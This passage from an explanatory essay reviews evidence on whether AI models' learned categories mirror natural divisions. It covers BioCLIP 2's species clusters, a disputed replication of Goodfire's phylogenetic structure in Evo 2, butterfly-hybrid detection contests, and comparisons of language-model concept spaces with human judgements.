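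The programs learned words for single categories most easily and did nearly as well with pairs of similar categories. Their accuracy dropped for moderately different pairs and was close to chance for the most distant ones. In another experiment, Vera chose pairs of categories that looked similar but differed in meaning, or the reverse. Visual similarity explained about 24.5% of the variation in accuracy left after accounting for meaning, while meaning explained only 0.2% of the variation left after accounting for visual similarity.

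These results support the argument that learners can pick up words from a few examples because they have already noticed the relevant patterns. They also show that ease of learning can fall gradually as a category becomes less coherent. But every invented word covered one or more whole categories. Vera did not test words whose boundaries differed slightly, such as "frog" with and without the most toad-like frogs, so the experiment cannot show whether a slightly different category would be about as easy to learn as the natural one.

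Vera also trained several programs on different examples and let them coordinate their use of the words. The programs came to agree, but mostly because they all used the same vision model. This fits the critics' view that agreement can come from similarity between learners. Testing how much the world itself contributes to agreement would require a separately trained vision model for each program.

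### BioCLIP 2 and variation within species

Models trained on real species can be compared more directly with biology. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model on 214 million images of living things from 952,257 taxa, mostly species. They paired each image with text giving the organism's common name, scientific name and place in the biological classification, and the model learned to put each image close to its own description and far from the others. Across ten tests, it classified an average of 64.1% of images correctly after seeing one example of each category, and 78.3% after seeing five.

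The model grouped images of each species into a tight cluster, but within each cluster it still separated young animals from adults and males from females, though the descriptions did not mention age or sex. Gu and colleagues compared versions trained on 1 million, 10 million, 50 million and 214 million images. With more images, the model got better both at recognising that a juvenile and an adult belonged to the same species and at telling them apart.

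The model could do both because it represented differences between species and differences within a species, such as age, in different directions. Imagine a map on which each species has its own location and height above the map shows age. As a bird grows up, its point can rise without moving towards another species. The training penalty depends mainly on location, so training does little to remove differences in height. Gu and colleagues proved a version of this for species whose descriptions the model represents in nearly perpendicular directions.

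They measured the separation by drawing an arrow from the average juvenile to the average adult and calculating the share of its squared length that lay along the map. An arrow that moves 3 units along the map and 4 units upwards has a share of 3² / (3² + 4²) = 0.36. A share of zero would mean that growing up had no effect on the animal's location on the map. The share fell as the number of training images grew.

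BioCLIP 2 represents species as groups and preserves variation within them. It also captures some graded differences between species. For instance, it arranges Darwin's finches roughly by beak size, a pattern the standard CLIP model does not show.

The species clusters are poor evidence that an independent learner would find the same groups, because taxonomists supplied the names. The team used reference lists to remove 407,000 of about 1.36 million initial classifications, including synonyms and provisional names. This was sensible for building a classifier, but it also removed many of the disagreements that make up the species problem. For example, whether training pulled all giraffes together or pushed them apart would depend on whether the lists recognised one giraffe species or four.

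An earlier comparison suggests that this influence is substantial. *BioCLIP* (2023), which describes the first version of the model, shows that both BioCLIP and ordinary CLIP separate large groups such as phyla. At lower levels of the classification, BioCLIP's clusters are clear while CLIP's are jumbled. BioCLIP was trained on more pictures of organisms as well as more species names, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the names.

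The tests of variation within species also leave out the hardest cases. Gu and colleagues compared juveniles with adults and males with females, which are fairly distinct categories, but did not test animals with known hybrid scores. Photographs of Scottish cats would show whether the model spreads hybrids evenly between the two parent groups or places most of them in one or the other. Running the same photographs through DINOv2 would help to show whether any gap between the groups came from the names used in training.

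### The tree of life in a genome model

A model that learns from DNA depends less on species names. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model that learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences by training on more than 9 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. In August 2025 the AI research company Goodfire published *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, which reports that the model's internal activity reflects how closely bacteria are related.

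Goodfire gave Evo 2 DNA from more than 2,400 bacterial species, in stretches of 4,000 letters that together covered about 5% of each genome. For each species, the researchers averaged the activity in one of the model's middle layers to get a single position. They then compared the distances between these positions with distances on an evolutionary tree.

Straight-line distances can miss a relationship if the positions lie on a curved surface, because the lines leave the surface. Goodfire therefore linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between species along these links. It also trained a simple program to find a flat, low-dimensional part of the space in which distances matched the tree as closely as possible.

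*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) reports an independent attempt to repeat the work with 2,458 species. In this table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with the tree, and 0 means no relationship.

| Distance compared with the tree | Goodfire | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Along the curved surface | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| In the flat part | 0.98 | 0.504 |

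Both teams found that Evo 2's activity reflects ancestry, but they disagree about how closely. In the flat part, Goodfire's correlation of 0.98 accounts for about 96% of the variation in tree distance, while the second team's 0.504 accounts for about 25%. Goodfire also used a harder test, since it checked its result on branches of the tree that the program had not seen. The second team checked species it had used for training, which should have raised its score.

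The second team had less than five days and one graphics processor. It took its species from three sections of a large dataset, which may have covered the tree unevenly, and Goodfire's description left out some details of the method. The lower figures are therefore weak evidence that Goodfire was wrong, but they show that the result depends on the choice of species or the method.

A correlation with the tree does not prove that the model represents ancestry. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the letters G and C and to share similar short sequences. A model could record these features to predict the next letter, and its activity would then follow the tree to some extent without representing ancestry. Researchers could check this by comparing bacteria that have similar proportions of G and C but are only distantly related.

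Evo 2's training data also included some human categories. According to the repeat study, one of the datasets contains labels giving each organism's classification, about every 131,000 letters. The second team removed these labels from the sequences it tested, but the model could already have learned from them.

Learning to predict sequences does not always teach a model the evolutionary tree. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* tests models trained on proteins and finds that they consistently fail to recover evolutionary relationships. A new model, Phyla, trained on 3,000 evolutionary trees, did 13% better than the next-best model at reconstructing trees and 10% better at grouping organisms.

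Some evidence also suggests that separate genome models converge. In *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, Wu (2026) trained GenomeOcean on DNA from environmental samples and found that a linear formula could largely convert between its representations and Evo 2's. But such a formula can blend separate quantities, so the models may hold the same information without dividing it into the same concepts.

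Evo 2 represents groups or a continuum depending on the level we examine. In the repeat study, several large classes of bacteria formed visible clusters, even in an early run with only 64 species. The distances between species also varied by degree, as they do on an evolutionary tree. Goodfire had earlier used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Evo 2 that matched standard biological concepts. The model therefore appears to contain both separate features and a graded map of relationships.

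Neither tree study can show whether there are gaps between species in Evo 2's space, because each species had only one position. Researchers would need many strains of each species, including some of the scarce pairs that share between 83% and 95% of their DNA. If the strains' DNA varied evenly but they fell into clear groups in the model's space, the model would be creating gaps. An equally even spread in the model's space would mean it was preserving the continuum.

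### Detecting butterfly hybrids

Hybrids are a sharper test of what a model has learned about intermediates. *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science* (2025) describes a contest to find hybrids in photographs of *Heliconius* butterflies. *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* each have many subspecies with different wing patterns. Where the two species live together, they have evolved to look alike, so predators that learn to avoid one also avoid the other. The contest's hybrids were crosses between subspecies of the same species.

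The training photographs showed pure subspecies of *H. erato* and one common type of hybrid. The test added *H. erato* hybrids from other pairs of parents, and *H. melpomene* hybrids whose parents resembled those of the common type. A program that had learned that a hybrid is intermediate between two subspecies should recognise all of these hybrids, whereas one that had learned only what the common type looks like should do well on that type and its *H. melpomene* mimic, and badly on the others.

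Ruan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Hybrid Butterfly Subspecies via Probability Filtering*, trained a program to treat hybrids as intermediates between their parent subspecies. They used the first BioCLIP to extract features from photographs, with 2,001 pure butterflies and 91 hybrids for training. A pure butterfly had a target probability of 1 for its own subspecies, while a hybrid had a target of 0.5 for each parent. After training, the program classed a butterfly as pure if one subspecies had a probability above 0.75. The program therefore produced graded probabilities, and the researchers chose the cutoff that turned them into labels.

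If we pick one hybrid and one pure butterfly at random, this program gives the hybrid the higher hybrid rating about 99% of the time for *H. erato* hybrids of the familiar type, and 81% of the time for the *H. melpomene* hybrids.

*AnomalyHybrid* (2025) reports results for all three types, with the programs set to accept 95% of pure butterflies. Simple classifiers that used DINOv2's features and the original training photographs detected between 85% and 92% of the familiar hybrids. The best overall score was 0.551, from a classifier that had also trained on artificial hybrids. This score is the harmonic mean of the detection rates for the three types, so a single low rate reduces it sharply. For example, rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have a harmonic mean of about 0.53.

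The gap between the programs' score on the familiar hybrids and their overall score suggests that they partly learned the familiar hybrid as one more category and had only a limited general concept of mixture. The artificial hybrids, which combined the outline of one butterfly with the colours of another, probably helped by showing the programs more kinds of mixture.

However, wing patterns are an imperfect guide to ancestry. Some hybrids look intermediate, but others look like one parent or have a new pattern, so a photograph may not contain enough information to identify them. A program could fail on such a butterfly even if it represented wing patterns perfectly. Researchers could use DNA from the same butterflies to test whether a program's probabilities rise smoothly with the hybrid score, and how often those probabilities are misleading.

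### Comparing people's categories with those of models

If people and AI systems both followed divisions in the world, they should agree about borderline members of a category as well as typical ones. Agreement about typical members is easier to find, but we would expect it even without natural categories, because language models learn from what people write. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and may keep the designs that succeed.

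Durstewitz and Buehler provide a rough measure of how well a language model's space matches people's judgements. They converted people's definitions of everyday concepts into positions in that space, removing the concept's name from each definition so that a phrase such as "a plant is" could not give the answer away. The definitions still fell into the right groups, with those of roses close together and those of jackets close together. The model placed "rose" and "jacket" roughly where people's descriptions would suggest.

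The match was much weaker within a concept. People were not perfectly consistent in choosing between descriptions such as an oak and an orchid, so the researchers put the highest achievable accuracy in predicting their choices at 89.3%. Predictions from the model's space were 63.0% accurate, only about a third of the way from guessing to that maximum. Three language models gave similar results.

*Back into Plato's Cave* found the same pattern for pictures and captions, with good agreement about broad groups and much less about the arrangement inside them. But the evidence is limited, because a short definition may leave out whatever made a person choose the oak. The models had also received extra training to match human judgements of similarity, so some of their agreement with people came from that training.

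Borderline members are harder to interpret, because a graded answer from a language model can have two causes. Suppose we describe a container halfway between a cup and a bowl, and the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.6. The model may have a single graded concept of a cup, or it may have learned from many writers who each draw a sharp line, 60% of whom would call this container a cup. To test which explanation is right, researchers could first show the model how a particular person had classified several other containers. If its answers for the halfway container then moved close to 0 or 1, the model would have learned different people's sharp concepts. If they stayed near 0.6 even for people who drew consistent lines, a single graded concept would be more likely.
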